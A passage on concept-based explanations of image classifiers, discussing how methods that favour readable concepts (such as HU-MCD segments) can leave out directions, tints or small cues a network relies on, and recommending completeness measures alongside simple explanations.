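A better method can sometimes improve both readability and completeness. HU-MCD did so for short lists, and Yeh and colleagues' concepts for artificial shapes were both recognisable and nearly complete. The two conflict when a network uses something people cannot easily recognise, because a method then has to include an unreadable concept or leave it out.

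Many methods favour readable concepts, either by rewarding them in training or by choosing which image regions to use. This can make a network seem simpler than it is. In the layer with "vehicle" weights of (3, 4), suppose the example images for the direction (1, 0) all show wheels, while those for (0.6, 0.8) look like an unrelated mixture. A method that rewards clear examples would choose (1, 0), even though its η is only 0.36 and the other direction's is 1. Readers would conclude that the network mainly looks for wheels, although the direction with the confusing examples describes its decision much better.

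HU-MCD's segments create a similar risk. A colour tint over the whole photograph has no outline, so it is unlikely to become a separate concept. A timestamp that covers less than 1% of the image is too small to be a segment, even if the network relies on it heavily. The effect of either may be counted in the leftover or in the concept for another object.

Zimmermann and colleagues warn of a related danger in training networks to score well on automated measures of readability. Such a network might score well while people still couldn't understand its decisions, and anyone who took the score as proof of transparency would then trust the network too much.

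Simple explanations may be the only ones people can use, but they should come with a measure of what they leave out. Prediction tests should also include images for which the part left out changes the output. A person who has learned only "wheels mean vehicle" may do well on ordinary street scenes and fail when the same wheels appear on a studio floor.
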